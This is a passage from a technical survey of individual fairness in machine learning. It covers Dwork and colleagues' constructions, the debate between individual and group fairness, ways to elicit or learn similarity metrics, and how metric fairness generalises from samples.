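Dwork and colleagues avoid this collapse with a two-step construction that requires parity and relaxes the Lipschitz condition between members of S and members of T, while keeping it within each group. They point out that preferential treatment by definition treats the groups differently, and that the relaxation makes particular sense when information about distances between the groups is less reliable than information about distances within them.

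1. Match each member of S to random stand-ins from T. Taken together, the matches must cover T evenly, up to a small tolerance ε, and similar members of S must have similar distributions over stand-ins. Of all the matchings that meet these conditions, choose the one with the smallest average distance between people and their stand-ins.
2. Solve the fairness linear program for T alone. The loss for each member of T now also includes the losses for the members of S matched to that person, weighted by the matching probabilities. Each member of S then gets the outcome probabilities of a randomly drawn stand-in.

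In the card example, the ten members of S with stronger credit get stand-ins with stronger credit. Each of the other 90 has an 8/9 chance of getting a stand-in with stronger credit and a 1/9 chance of getting one with weaker credit. If the vendor's best rule for T is to show the better card only to the stronger cluster, 90% of T will see it. On average, 90% of S will see it too, including the ten with stronger credit and 80 of the others.

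The construction preserves parity up to ε. It also preserves the Lipschitz condition within T, because the linear program enforces it there, and within S, because mapping stand-ins to outcomes is another case of later processing. It does not enforce the condition between members of S and members of T. For example, a member of S with weaker credit has an 89% chance of seeing the better card, while an equally creditworthy member of T has no chance of seeing it.

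Dwork and colleagues proved a limit on this violation. For each member of S, there is a largest amount by which the condition fails when they are compared with anyone in T. The average of these amounts over S is at most the average distance between people and their stand-ins. In the card example both averages are 0.8, so the violation can reach the limit. The limit does not help the 90 members of T with weaker credit, since the violation is large whenever the groups are far apart.

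Matching on distance protects the ten members of S with stronger credit, because their stand-ins have strong credit too. A simpler approach would be to impose parity and delete every constraint between S and T, but the vendor could then show the better card to the 90 members of S with weaker credit and withhold it from the ten. That rule would satisfy parity and the Lipschitz condition within each group, but it would also set up the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent.

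The second step can also leave out the losses for S, so that the vendor does not influence how S is treated. Dwork and colleagues suggest this, for example, when the vendor has done no market research on S. They leave open how to treat overlapping protected groups.

### Adjusting the metric instead

Another way to achieve parity is to keep the Lipschitz condition for everyone and change the distances. One argument for affirmative action is that a metric based on past achievement does not capture potential that people could not develop because of unequal access to resources. On this view, the strongest members of S resemble the strongest members of T, even if their measured scores are lower. Dwork and colleagues therefore propose adjusting the distances between the groups while preserving those within each group, except perhaps for rescaling. They seek the metric closest to the original under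 which S and T have a small earthmover distance. By the earthmover theorem, every rule that is fair under the new metric then has nearly equal rates for the two groups.

Dwork and colleagues note that some college admissions offices already do something similar by adding points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students. If the distribution of scores in S is the same as in T but shifted down by 100 points, adding 100 points to every score in S reduces the earthmover distance to zero. If the two distributions have different shapes, a flat bonus leaves some distance between them.

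The two routes can lead to similar decisions, but the value judgement enters at a different point in each. With the two-step construction, designers accept the original metric and openly depart from it. If they adjust the metric instead, they are in effect claiming that the original distances were wrong, and they have to defend that claim.

### Whether the two kinds of fairness conflict

The collapse in the card example suggests a general conflict between individual and group fairness. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* states that, under common conditions, no rule can satisfy both except in trivial cases, but the theorem it cites is narrower than this claim.

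Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, start with a model's numerical predictions, such as college grades predicted from test scores, and look for the smallest adjustment that gives men and women the same distribution of predictions. When the groups are equally large, this adjustment averages the two groups' predictions at each percentile. If the man at the 70th percentile of men has a predicted grade of 3.0 and the woman at the 70th percentile of women has 3.4, both get 3.2. But a man and a woman with the same original prediction are usually at different percentiles of their groups, so they end up with different predictions. Because the distance between their original predictions is zero, this difference violates the Lipschitz condition for any constant.

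This rules out only the adjustment that changes the predictions least, along with partial versions of it. Other rules can satisfy both requirements. Suppose a score has three levels, 0.2 apart, with group S split 40%, 20% and 40% across them and group T split 30%, 40% and 30%. Approving 20% of people at the bottom level, 40% in the middle and 60% at the top satisfies the Lipschitz condition, favours higher scores and approves exactly 40% of each group. These groups differ only in how spread out their scores are. When one group scores lower throughout, as in the card example, no rule that favours higher scores can equalise the approval rates without using group membership.

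Xu and Strohmer also assume a metric that ignores group membership. If the metric places a man and a woman with the same raw prediction some distance apart, their argument no longer applies. They found that the conflict can also disappear under a weaker condition, which requires only that people less than ε apart get predictions less than δ apart. This condition allows people at distance zero to get slightly different predictions.

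Much therefore depends on whether the metric should take group membership into account. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace that choice to beliefs about the data. They distinguish the construct space, the qualities on which a decision should depend, from the observed space, the measurements that stand in for those qualities. For instance, a college may want applicants with perseverance but has only their survey answers to judge it by.

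One belief is "what you see is what you get", meaning that distances between people in the data are close to the true distances. Friedler and colleagues proved that, if this is true, a rule that is individually fair on the data is also fair with respect to people's true qualities, apart from a small error. The rival belief is "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have nearly the same distribution of true qualities, or that the decision-maker should treat them as if they did. Under this belief, a rule that equalises outcomes between groups avoids discrimination, which Friedler and colleagues define as distorting the distances between groups more than the distances within them.

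Each type of rule does harm if the belief behind it is wrong. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend equally often, where the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. An individually fair rule based on arrest records would carry the bias in arrests into sentencing. But if the groups do differ, equalising their outcomes gives some people worse decisions than less qualified members of the other group. Nobody can observe the true qualities directly, so the data cannot show which belief is right.

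The groups may also really differ, but by less than the measurements indicate. Friedler and colleagues show that an individually fair rule then carries this exaggeration into its decisions, while a rule that equalises the groups removes the real difference as well. An adjusted metric could in principle correct for the exaggeration alone, but only if someone knew its size.

Friedler and colleagues classify "Fairness Through Awareness" as "what you see is what you get" because it assumes that the true distances are available. They describe the earthmover theorem as a special case that needs both beliefs, since the metric must be accurate and the groups must be close under it. The label fits the basic framework better than it fits the proposal to adjust the metric, which assumes that observed distances can mislead.

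In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues that the two kinds of fairness do not rest on opposing principles. Individual fairness is based on consistency, which means treating like cases alike. Group fairness is based on egalitarianism, particularly the idea that people should not be disadvantaged by circumstances beyond their control. Consistency alone does not determine which cases are alike, so whoever sets a similarity metric has to decide which circumstances to discount. Individual fairness therefore requires egalitarian judgements too.

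Binns illustrates this with a bank whose records show that women repay less reliably than men. If the bank finds that its clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines, it can correct the women's repayment records before measuring similarity, or it can impose statistical parity. Both measures reflect the same belief about the cause of the gap. If the bank instead concludes that the gap reflects free choices, it can use the uncorrected records, or it can adopt a group measure called equal calibration, which requires a predicted repayment rate to be equally accurate for men and women. The conflict is therefore between beliefs about the cause, and each belief can be applied through either an individual or a group measure.

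This argument is persuasive about motives, but measures with the same motive can still lead to different decisions. Parity constrains only the overall rates, while a corrected metric also constrains who gets the loans. The corrected metric brings the rates together only if the correction makes the earthmover distance between the groups small. Binns accepts that it is hard, empirically and politically, to decide how much of a gap comes from injustice. Binns rejects the idea that individual fairness treats people as true individuals, because anyone with the same recorded features gets the same treatment.

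Researchers who want both kinds of fairness usually relax at least one. When Zuo and Khalili extended their random thresholds to several groups, they noted that exact parity can leave the problem with no solution, so they allowed a tolerance. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, likewise propose keeping group differences in one type of error within a small margin.

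The 2026 review of trade-offs covers 16 works that address both kinds of fairness. The most common technique adds two penalties to the model's training loss, one for inequality between groups and one for inconsistency between similar individuals. A large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh a penalty, so this technique guarantees neither kind of fairness. The review found little guidance on how heavily to weight each penalty. The evidence is also narrow because nine of the 16 works use the same dataset of German credit applicants. Only nine of the 16 have public code.

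Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, test a method that aims at both kinds of fairness. For simplicity, they measure similarity as the straight-line distance between people's features. Binns would expect this measure to conflict with parity, because using an unadjusted metric assumes that the gap between groups is deserved, while requiring parity assumes that it is unjust. Such tests cannot show whether parity would also conflict with a metric corrected for disadvantage.

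## Where can the similarity metric come from?

The fairness linear program and the earthmover theorem both take the similarity metric as given. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to capture who is truly alike for a task or, failing that, society's best current approximation. They expected this to be difficult and suggested several sources without testing any of them. Later researchers have tried questioning people and estimating a metric from data.

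### The original proposals

The simplest source is a score that an institution already uses. Lenders compare applicants by credit score, and some colleges combine test results with grades. On a chosen scale, the difference between two scores is a distance. Dwork and colleagues noted that a single score looks more like a measure of quality than of similarity. They also pointed to AALIM, an IBM project that helps heart doctors by finding earlier patients with similar scans, heart sounds and reports. It did not yet produce the kind of distance their framework requires.

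A regulator could impose a metric, or a civil rights organisation could propose one, but whoever is responsible for it still has to work out the distances. Dwork and colleagues thought that existing machine learning techniques could help calculate them, especially between two people in the same group. Comparisons between groups may need human insight, and for these they suggested metric labelling. Designers first build a metric for the general population. They then use expert knowledge of both groups to match each member of the protected group to a comparable member of the general population, whose distances that person takes on. In the earlier hiring example, they would match the protected group's engineers to the majority's economists.

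Dwork and colleagues also considered letting the users of an online service say which attributes should not count, perhaps by choosing from a menu of metrics. Redundant encoding is a risk, because other data can reveal an attribute that a user has ruled out. They left open whether the framework still makes sense when different people have different metrics.

Dwork and colleagues' last proposal was an expert panel. They assumed that a correct metric d\* exists and that experts can, with some effort, state d\*(x, y) for any pair. A pool of 1,000 applicants contains 499,500 pairs, far too many to assess individually, so they asked how few questions would be enough to build a metric within a factor C of d\* for every pair. With C = 2, a true distance of 0.1 could be estimated as anything between 0.05 and 0.2. They left the question open but noted that it resembles the problem of building spanners,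 which are sparse networks that approximate all the distances in a larger set.

### Why an underestimate is enough

In that example, if the metric gives 0.2 when the true distance is 0.1, the lender may treat two similar people too differently. If it gives 0.05, the lender must treat them more alike than necessary, which costs money but is still fair. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, used this asymmetry to build a method based on submetrics, which are sets of distances that never exceed the true ones. Any rule that is fair under a submetric is also fair under the true metric.

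Setting every distance to zero produces a submetric, but it forces the lender to treat everyone identically. The aim is therefore to preserve as much of the true distances as possible.

Ilvento starts by choosing one person r, called the representative, and uses only the distances between r and everyone else. The estimated distance between any two people x and y is

|d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

By the triangle inequality, d(r, x) is at most d(r, y) + d(x, y), and the same is true with x and y swapped. The estimate therefore cannot exceed d(x, y).

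Underestimating a distance can worsen the lender's best fair result, as the example of the three loan applicants shows. Their true distances are d(a, b) = 0.1, d(b, c) = 0.2 and d(a, c) = 0.3. With a as the representative, the estimate for b and c is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which is correct. With b as the representative, the estimate for a and c is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, a third of the true distance. The lender must then approve c with probability 0.9 instead of 0.7, and its best fair result falls from 1.4 to 1.2.

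### Replacing hard questions with easy ones

The method still needs the distances from r. Ilvento assumes that people find it hard to put consistent numbers on similarity and much easier to answer a triplet question, such as "Is r more similar to x or to y?" The person who answers is the arbiter. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sort everyone by distance from r. Each new person goes into the sorted list by binary search, with a triplet question at each comparison.
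2. Ask for the numerical distance from r to the first and last people in the list. If the two answers differ by more than a chosen tolerance α, split the list in half and do the same for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that stretch the first person's distance.
3. Estimate the distance between any two people as the difference between their labels.

Suppose that six applicants lie at these distances from r and that the tolerance is 0.1.

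| Applicant | True distance from r | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Sorting them takes at most 11 triplet questions. The arbiter then gives distances for applicants 1 and 6, which differ by 0.48, so the list splits in two. The distances for applicants 3 and 4 show that each half spans less than 0.1, and the arbiter never has to give one for applicants 2 and 5.

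Rounding can make an estimate slightly too large. The labels put applicants 3 and 4 at a distance of 0.40, but their distances from r differ by only 0.34, which could be their true distance. The overestimate is never more than α, so subtracting α from every estimate removes it. Here, that leaves a safe distance of 0.30.

For N people, the method takes on the order of N log N triplet questions. Ilvento gives the number of numerical questions as on the order of 1/α or log N, whichever is larger, but the proof treats α as a constant, and in the worst case the number is closer to 1/α times log N. With 1,000 people and a tolerance of 0.1, sorting takes about 9,000 triplet questions. The arbiter then answers about 30 numerical questions if people are evenly spread and at most about 140 if they are not, compared with 999 if asked for every distance from r directly.

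### Several representatives

An estimate based on a single representative can miss large differences. Two people who are both 0.5 from r get an estimated distance of 0, whether they are identical or 1 apart. Ilvento therefore repeats the procedure with other representatives and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. This is still safe, because no estimate exceeds the true distance. If either member of a pair is within γ of some representative, the largest estimate falls short of the true distance by at most 2γ, apart from rounding.

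Random representatives work well where people are crowded together, because a random pick is likely to land near many of them. In one of Ilvento's illustrations, 31% of an invented population have at least 4% of the population within a distance of 0.1. By Ilvento's formula, about 155 random representatives give a 95% chance that everyone in that 31% has a representative within 0.3. Sorting 1,000 people around each representative would take about 1.4 million triplet questions. Ilvento calls these guarantees conservative and suggests choosing each new representative away from the earlier ones, which should reduce the number needed.

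The arbiter does not have to assess every future applicant, because a learning algorithm can learn from the sorted sample. For each representative and each of several cut-off distances, the algorithm predicts whether a new person is within that distance of the representative. Together, these predictions place the new person on the scale. This assumes that the recorded features contain enough information for the predictions. If arbiters agree with one another but no algorithm can reproduce their judgements, Ilvento suggests that people may need to keep making the decision.

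### What the method assumes about the arbiter

The arbiter must be fair-minded, free of explicit bias, honest and familiar with the field. Ilvento also assumes a single arbiter or several who all agree, whose opinions do not change during the questioning and whose numerical answers match their comparisons. In a relaxed version, arbiters can call a comparison too close to decide and can give slightly wrong numbers. The number of numerical questions then no longer grows with the number of people, but the metric has larger errors.

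The method also depends on the triangle inequality. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) warns that people's judgements of similarity may violate it and may not fit any simple formula. Suppose an arbiter puts x at 0.1 from r and y at 0.6 from r, but considers x and y to be only 0.2 apart. The method estimates the distance between x and y as 0.5, so it allows a lender to treat them far more differently than the arbiter would accept. The problem comes from inferring one distance from two others. Dwork and colleagues' fairness condition does not itself need the triangle inequality, and methods in which an auditor only points out unfair pairs avoid the problem.

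### What happened when researchers asked people

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, asked which pairs of people deserved equal treatment and trained a classifier on the answers without building a metric. They used records from Broward County, Florida, on defendants assessed with COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether someone will reoffend. Each of 43 undergraduates saw 50 random pairs of defendants, with their age, sex, race, criminal record and current charge, but not whether they had reoffended. The researchers gave the students no guidance about fairness and asked them whether the two people in each pair should get the same prediction.

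For each student, Jung and colleagues looked for the most accurate classifier whose predicted probabilities differed by at most γ within every pair the student had marked as equal. Their full framework also accepts one-sided judgements, such as "A should do at least as well as B". A metric cannot express these, because the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A.

Some students' judgements allowed large gains in fairness for a slight loss of accuracy, while others produced the worst possible trade-off, no better than mixing the most accurate classifier with random guesses. The lowest possible error rate was 32% and the worst was 50%. With γ set at 0.3, error rates for students who had each imposed about 16 constraints varied by nearly 8 percentage points. Students who imposed more constraints tended to have higher error rates (a correlation of 0.69), but the choice of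 pairs clearly mattered too.

The researchers then pooled all 1,432 constraints. A classifier could match the lowest error rate while violating the average constraint by about 25%, and they took this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. Satisfying a panel's judgements may therefore raise the error rate less if the designers can set some of them aside, but someone has to decide whose judgements to set aside.

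These results measure disagreement only indirectly. Each student judged a separate random set of pairs, so the study shows how much enforcing their judgements reduces accuracy, but not how often two students would disagree about the same pair. The students were also not people affected by COMPAS, and Jung and colleagues warned against drawing policy conclusions from the results.

*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) used the same court data and analysed answers from 20 people in the United States who said they had served on a jury. All 20 rated the same 200 defendants on a five-point scale for how likely they were to reoffend, and said whether to grant each one bail. On average, participants granted bail to 19% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 76.5%.

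People who seem to disagree deeply about fairness may still agree about who is similar to whom. Two jurors can agree on which defendants are alike and still set different cut-offs for bail, and two lenders with opposite aims can use the same metric of creditworthiness.

Wang and colleagues then derived metrics from the risk ratings, treating defendants with similar ratings as similar people. Such ratings are easier to obtain than triplet answers because many institutions already hold records of past assessments. But the approach assumes that jurors' judgements about risk reflect their views about fairness. On defendants not used in training, the learned metrics matched the jurors' ratings better than straight-line distance between features did.

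The gains were small when the researchers used COMPAS's own scores instead of the jurors' ratings. Guessing would get half of the triplets wrong. In the broadest test, the share that the metric got wrong fell from 40% to 38%. It fell from 35% to 30% when the two defendants being compared with a third had scores more than four points apart.

### Estimating a metric from data

Wang and colleagues used a family of distances called Mahalanobis distances, which most work on estimating metrics also uses. If x and y are lists of two people's features, then

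d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ K (x − y),

where the matrix K gives a weight to each feature and each combination of features. If K gives a feature no weight at all, people who differ only in that feature are at distance 0. Learning the metric means estimating K, which assumes that a single set of weights suits everyone.

*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) presents two methods. The first, FACE, starts from groups of examples that should count as similar. Whatever varies most within such a group should be irrelevant to the task, so FACE finds the few directions of greatest variation and gives them no weight in the metric.

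They tested FACE on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Embeddings often pick up prejudice from the text they are trained on, for example by associating European-American names with pleasant words more strongly than African-American names. The researchers reasoned that names should not matter in a task like screening CVs, so they used 1,200 popular baby names as a group of equivalent examples. The resulting metric made five of seven unwanted associations statistically insignificant, including some that had nothing to do with names, but it failed to remove the one linking mathematics with men and the arts with women. It kept harmless associations, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects.

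FACE's error has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. The other is 1/(ρ − 1), which collecting more examples does not reduce. Here ρ measures how much larger the irrelevant variation within a group is than all the other variation. This part is 0.1 if ρ is 11, but if ρ is 2 it is 1, the largest error possible on this scale, and the guarantee is worthless. FACE therefore assumes that people grouped as alike differ almost entirely in irrelevant ways.

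The second method, EXPLORE, uses pairs of people that someone has marked as comparable or not comparable. It assumes the chance of a "comparable" mark is 2/(1 + e^s), where s is the squared distance between the two people. The chance is 100% when s is 0, about 54% when s is 1 and about 9% when s is 3. EXPLORE chooses the weights that make the observed marks most likely. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend EXPLORE when judgements are inconsistent and FACE when people can agree on groups.

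*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) estimates a metric from triplet questions alone and allows for mistakes by the experts. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons in which experts make more errors when the two distances are similar. If the squared distances from i to j and from i to k differ by 1, an expert correctly names the closer person 73% of the time, rising to 95% if they differ by 3.

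The natural way to estimate K is gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to make the experts' answers more likely. From a poor first guess, it may reach the right answer slowly or not at all. Olson and colleagues therefore first use the answers to estimate the distances between all pairs, then derive a starting value for K from those distances. They proved that this starting value is close enough for gradient descent to converge quickly. After T steps with n people, the error in K is at most a constant times e^(−T) + 1/n.

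The guarantee requires the true metric to be a Mahalanobis distance that depends on only a few combinations of features. Ilvento gives a reason to expect something similar, which is that someone comparing college applications cannot hold every detail in mind and probably judges applicants on a few broad qualities such as talent and work ethic. The guarantee also requires the experts to answer a fixed share of all possible triplets, which is hard in practice. Olson and colleagues' experiments on artificial data used half of all triplets for 120 people, or about 840,000 answers. By comparison, Wang and colleagues' jurors needed about 71 minutes to assess 200 defendants.

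The researchers generated both the true metric and the answers to these questions by computer, without asking any experts. They did the same in experiments with real data on employment, credit card defaults and diabetes. Their estimates approached the true metric in every case. When they trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated metric, a measure of unfairness differed by less than 1% from its value under the true metric. These experiments show that the method works when its assumptions are true, but they do not test whether experts' answers fit a Bradley-Terry model. Unlike a submetric, the estimate can be too high for some pairs, so a rule that is fair under it may be slightly unfair under the true metric.

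Another way to reduce the number of questions is to predict the missing answers. In *FairExpand*, Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025) start with known similarities between some members of a network, such as the users of a website. They train a model to treat those pairs alike, use its output to predict which other pairs are similar, and repeat. They also add a few random pairs each time, because otherwise the predictions would cluster around people whose similarities are already known. The approach relies on the known pairs being a good guide to the rest, so mistakes in them can spread through the network.

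### Whether a learned metric carries bias on

One objection is that a metric learned from biased judgements will reproduce the bias. Suppose a man and a woman are equally likely to repay a loan, but an arbiter consistently places women 0.2 below men with the same prospects. A method that learns accurately from this arbiter will place them 0.2 apart. A lender can then approve the man with probability 0.7 and the woman with probability 0.5 and still pass any check against the metric. By the earthmover theorem, approval rates for otherwise identical groups of men and women could differ by 20 percentage points.

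Asking the experts more questions does not correct a prejudice they all share. The Bradley-Terry model treats mistakes as random, so they cancel out over many answers. A shared prejudice does not cancel out, so the estimate converges on the prejudiced metric.

Metrics learned from records have the same problem. In a second experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues used a dataset of 48,842 people and their incomes. They counted a man and a woman as comparable if both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less, and any two people on opposite sides of that line as not comparable, without anyone judging whether the pairs were alike. If an employer underpaid a woman and she fell below the line as a result, these labels made her incomparable to an equally capable man above it. The researchers also removed the features' best linear predictor of gender from the metric, which limits how far the metric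 can separate men from women but does not correct the labels.

In *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, Cerbone (2021) gives the example of delivery robots that avoid areas with a history of heavy policing. Treating residents of the same area alike does not remove that bias. Like Binns, Cerbone also worries that calling two people similar already requires some idea of what is fair.

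People can sometimes correct for bias that a dataset would pass on. Jung and colleagues point out that a student who believed the police targeted minorities could discount their criminal records when comparing defendants. A metric fitted to arrest data cannot do this by itself. Ilvento also proposes checking the arbiters by asking them whether a sensitive feature such as race should affect a particular comparison. If an arbiter says no, other arbiters judge the same case with that feature hidden or changed, and a different answer suggests unconscious bias. Ilvento accepts that this check is incomplete, since other details can reveal the feature and some fair judgements depend on knowing it.

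Using several arbiters helps if only some of them are biased. For small disagreements, Ilvento suggests taking the smallest distance that any arbiter gives. One arbiter who puts the man and the woman at distance 0 then overrules all those who say 0.2. But an arbiter who sees no differences between any applicants would force the lender to treat everyone the same. Ilvento recommends discussion for serious disagreements and leaves the choice of arbiters to policy and public debate.

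These methods therefore cannot detect bias from their inputs alone, as the objection says. The experiment with names succeeded because the researchers started from a moral judgement few would dispute, that a person's name should not matter, and had a separate test for prejudice in word embeddings. Lending and sentencing have no equally uncontroversial starting point. Olson and colleagues measured success against a metric they had generated themselves, and Wang and colleagues against the ratings of the same jurors, so neither result shows whether a learned metric is biased. Mukherjee and colleagues did test for bias in the income experiment. They compared rates of correct predictions across genders and races, and checked whether predictions stayed the same when a person's gender or race changed. But these tests cannot show whether the recorded incomes resulted from discrimination.

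Publishing the metric, as Dwork and colleagues wanted, gives people a way to challenge such bias. In the loan example, the woman could see that her distance from the man is 0.2 and ask the lender or regulator to justify it.

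## Does fairness on a training sample extend to new people?

Even with a metric that everyone accepts, a lender still has to design its rule using past applicants and then apply it to people who are not in the data. A property of a rule generalises if, when it holds on a large enough random sample (the training set), it also holds on the population the sample was drawn from. Computer scientists have studied the generalisation of accuracy for decades. A rule that stores the right answer for every past applicant may do no better than guessing on new ones, a failure known as overfitting. A rule can also overfit on fairness, by treating the applicants in the training set fairly and new ones unfairly.

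Dwork and colleagues described a simple way to extend a fair rule to new people. The lender gives each newcomer the same probabilities as the most similar person the rule already covers. If every newcomer is within distance ε of someone the rule covers, the approval chances of any two newcomers differ by at most the distance between them plus 2ε. With ε = 0.05, two newcomers at distance 0.1 could have approval chances up to 0.2 apart.

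This method needs a sample without gaps. If the metric is the difference between credit scores on a scale from 0 to 1, ten people with evenly spaced scores are enough to put everyone within 0.05 of one of them. If the metric is the largest difference across five such scores, the same coverage takes 100,000 people, and a random sample would need many more.

### Why exact fairness does not generalise

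Machine learning algorithms usually search a class of formulas, such as all weighted sums of an applicant's features, for the one that does best on the training set. The chosen formula can then give a probability to anyone, including people outside that set. In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, Rothblum and Yona (2018) asked whether such a formula stays fair when the learner knows the whole metric but sees only a random sample of people.

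A rule that satisfies the exact Lipschitz condition on a training sample can violate it for new people. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 belongs to a small group. A random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 90% chance of including no one from that group. If it includes none, a rule that refuses the whole group and approves otherwise identical people would satisfy the condition for every pair in the sample. Among 50 million applicants, that rule would unfairly refuse 5,000. A larger sample is more likely to include people from small groups, but it can always miss a still smaller group.

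### Approximate metric-fairness

Rothblum and Yona therefore relaxed the condition. Let h(x) be the probability that the rule approves x. The rule is approximately metric-fair, with parameters α and γ, if two people x and x′ drawn at random from the population satisfy

Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α.

A pair of people counts as a violation if their chances differ by more than the permitted difference plus a slack γ, and α is the largest share of random pairs that may be violations. With γ = 0.05, two applicants at distance 0.1 may have approval chances up to 0.15 apart. With α = 0.01, up to 1% of pairs may exceed their limit, which is about 5,000 pairs among 1,000 applicants. Setting both γ and α to 0 restores the original condition.

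The definition does not limit how large a violation can be. Within the permitted 1%, a rule can approve one person with certainty and refuse an identical person with certainty.

### Who loses protection

A single person has no guarantee of fair treatment. Each of 1,000 applicants appears in 999 pairs, or 0.2% of the total, so a rule with α = 0.01 can treat one applicant unfairly compared with everyone else. It can also treat a group of up to about α/2 of the population, here 0.5%, unfairly compared with everyone outside it, because nearly 1% of random pairs contain one member of that group and one outsider.

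Rothblum and Yona also proved a limit on how many people can have a serious complaint, meaning that the rule treats them unfairly compared with more than a share b of the population. If at most a share α of all pairs are violations, at most α/b of people can have such a complaint. With α = 0.01, at most 10% of people are treated unfairly compared with more than a tenth of the population, and at most 2% compared with more than half. If more people had such complaints, more than 1% of all pairs would be violations.

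They conclude that the definition protects every group significantly larger than α, on average, including groups that nobody listed in advance. This overstates the protection when similar people are rare. The definition limits violations to a fraction α of all pairs, including pairs at distance 1, which can never be violations. Suppose a protected group makes up 10% of applicants, another 5% are outsiders identical to them for the task, and everyone else is at distance 1 from both. A lender could refuse the whole group and approve all the identical outsiders. Only 2 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1% of random pairs would be violations, so the rule would pass with α = 0.01, although the group is ten times as large as α. A regulator would therefore need to consider how many pairs are comparable when setting α.

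### Learning rules that are fair and accurate

A constant rule, which treats everyone the same, is exactly fair to new people too, so the learner also has to be accurate. Rothblum and Yona built on probably approximately correct learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In that model, a learner must find a rule whose error is close to the lowest in its class, with high probability over the random sample.

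Their version is probably approximately correct and fair learning. Here the error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the true outcome, so a prediction of 0.7 for someone who repays counts as 0.3. For any metric and any population, the learner must meet two requirements, except with a small probability δ that covers cases such as an unrepresentative sample:

- The rule is approximately metric-fair on the whole population, with the required α and γ.
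- Its error is at most ε above that of a fair benchmark, the most accurate rule in the class that meets somewhat stricter fairness limits.

In strong learning, the benchmark's limits approach α and γ as the sample grows, while in relaxed learning they stay stricter however much data the learner has, which makes the benchmark easier to match. Rothblum and Yona's efficient learners, which limit the total size of violations instead of counting them, achieve only the relaxed form. If α and γ are both 0.1, the learned rule may violate the condition for up to 10% of pairs with a slack of 0.1, but its benchmark might be the most accurate rule that violates it for at most 0.5% of pairs with a slack of 0.005. Every exactly fair rule in the class also meets those stricter limits, so the learned rule is at least nearly as accurate as the best of them.

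The benchmark may still be inaccurate if the metric puts people who repay next to people who default, and more data does not help.

### How large the sample must be

Whether fairness on a training sample extends to new people depends on how flexible the class of rules is. Rothblum and Yona measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is the class's ability to fit noise. To compute it, we flip a coin for each person in the sample. A rule's score is the sum of the probabilities it gives to people with heads, minus the sum for people with tails, divided by the number of people. The Rademacher complexity is the highest score any rule in the class gets in a round of flips, averaged over many rounds.

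A class with a single rule scores 0 on average, while a class containing every possible rule scores 0.5 however large the sample is, because some rule always matches the coins perfectly. A rule from the larger class can also look fair on any sample and treat everyone else arbitrarily. For the linear rules in the paper, the complexity is at most 1/(2√m) for a sample of m people, which is 0.005 for 10,000 people.

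Suppose a class has complexity r/√m, and the lender will accept an increase of a in α and of g in γ when it moves from the sample to the population. Rothblum and Yona's generalisation theorem gives a sufficient sample size on the order of

r² ln(1/δ) / (a² g²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that is approximately metric-fair on the sample with parameters α and γ is then approximately metric-fair on the population with parameters α + a and γ + g. The guarantee covers all the rules at once because the learner picks its rule after seeing the sample.

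Halving either a or g quadruples the sample size, and halving both multiplies it by 16. The paper's introduction gives a smaller sample size for strong learning, but the detailed proof supports only the larger one. The smaller size grows with the inverse square of the smallest tolerance.

The constants in the proof are so large that, for linear rules with a and g both equal to 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires a sample of about 82 million people. The theorem shows that fairness generalises and how the sample should grow, but it is of little use for deciding how many applicants a bank needs. This figure is for the worst case, and a smaller sample may well be enough in practice.

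Checking one finished rule takes far less data. If a regulator draws 150 random pairs of people whom the lender did not use in training, then with 95% confidence the true share of violations is at most 0.1 higher than the share among those pairs. This requires 300 people, while a margin of 0.01 requires about 30,000.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof must handle two features of fairness that ordinary accuracy lacks. The first is that fairness concerns pairs of people, and pairs that share a person are not independent. In a sample of 1,000 people, one unusual applicant affects 999 pairs. Rothblum and Yona divide the sample into 500 pairs that share no members. These pairs are independent random draws from the population of pairs, so standard results on averages apply. Any division works, provided it does not depend on how the rule treats people. Averaging over all the pairs would also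 give a valid guarantee, but one that tightens no faster as the sample grows.

The other difficulty is that a violation is all or nothing. A pair counts as 0 if it stays within the permitted difference and 1 if it exceeds it even slightly, so a tiny change in a rule can change its score a great deal. The standard argument, which uses the complexity of a class of rules to limit its generalisation error, requires a score that changes gradually.

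Rothblum and Yona replace the jump with a ramp. Suppose γ = 0.05 and g = 0.1. A pair whose chances exceed its distance by up to 0.05 scores 0, one that exceeds it by 0.15 or more scores 1, and the score rises in a straight line in between. The ramp lies below a jump at 0.05 and above a jump at 0.15, which gives a chain of comparisons:

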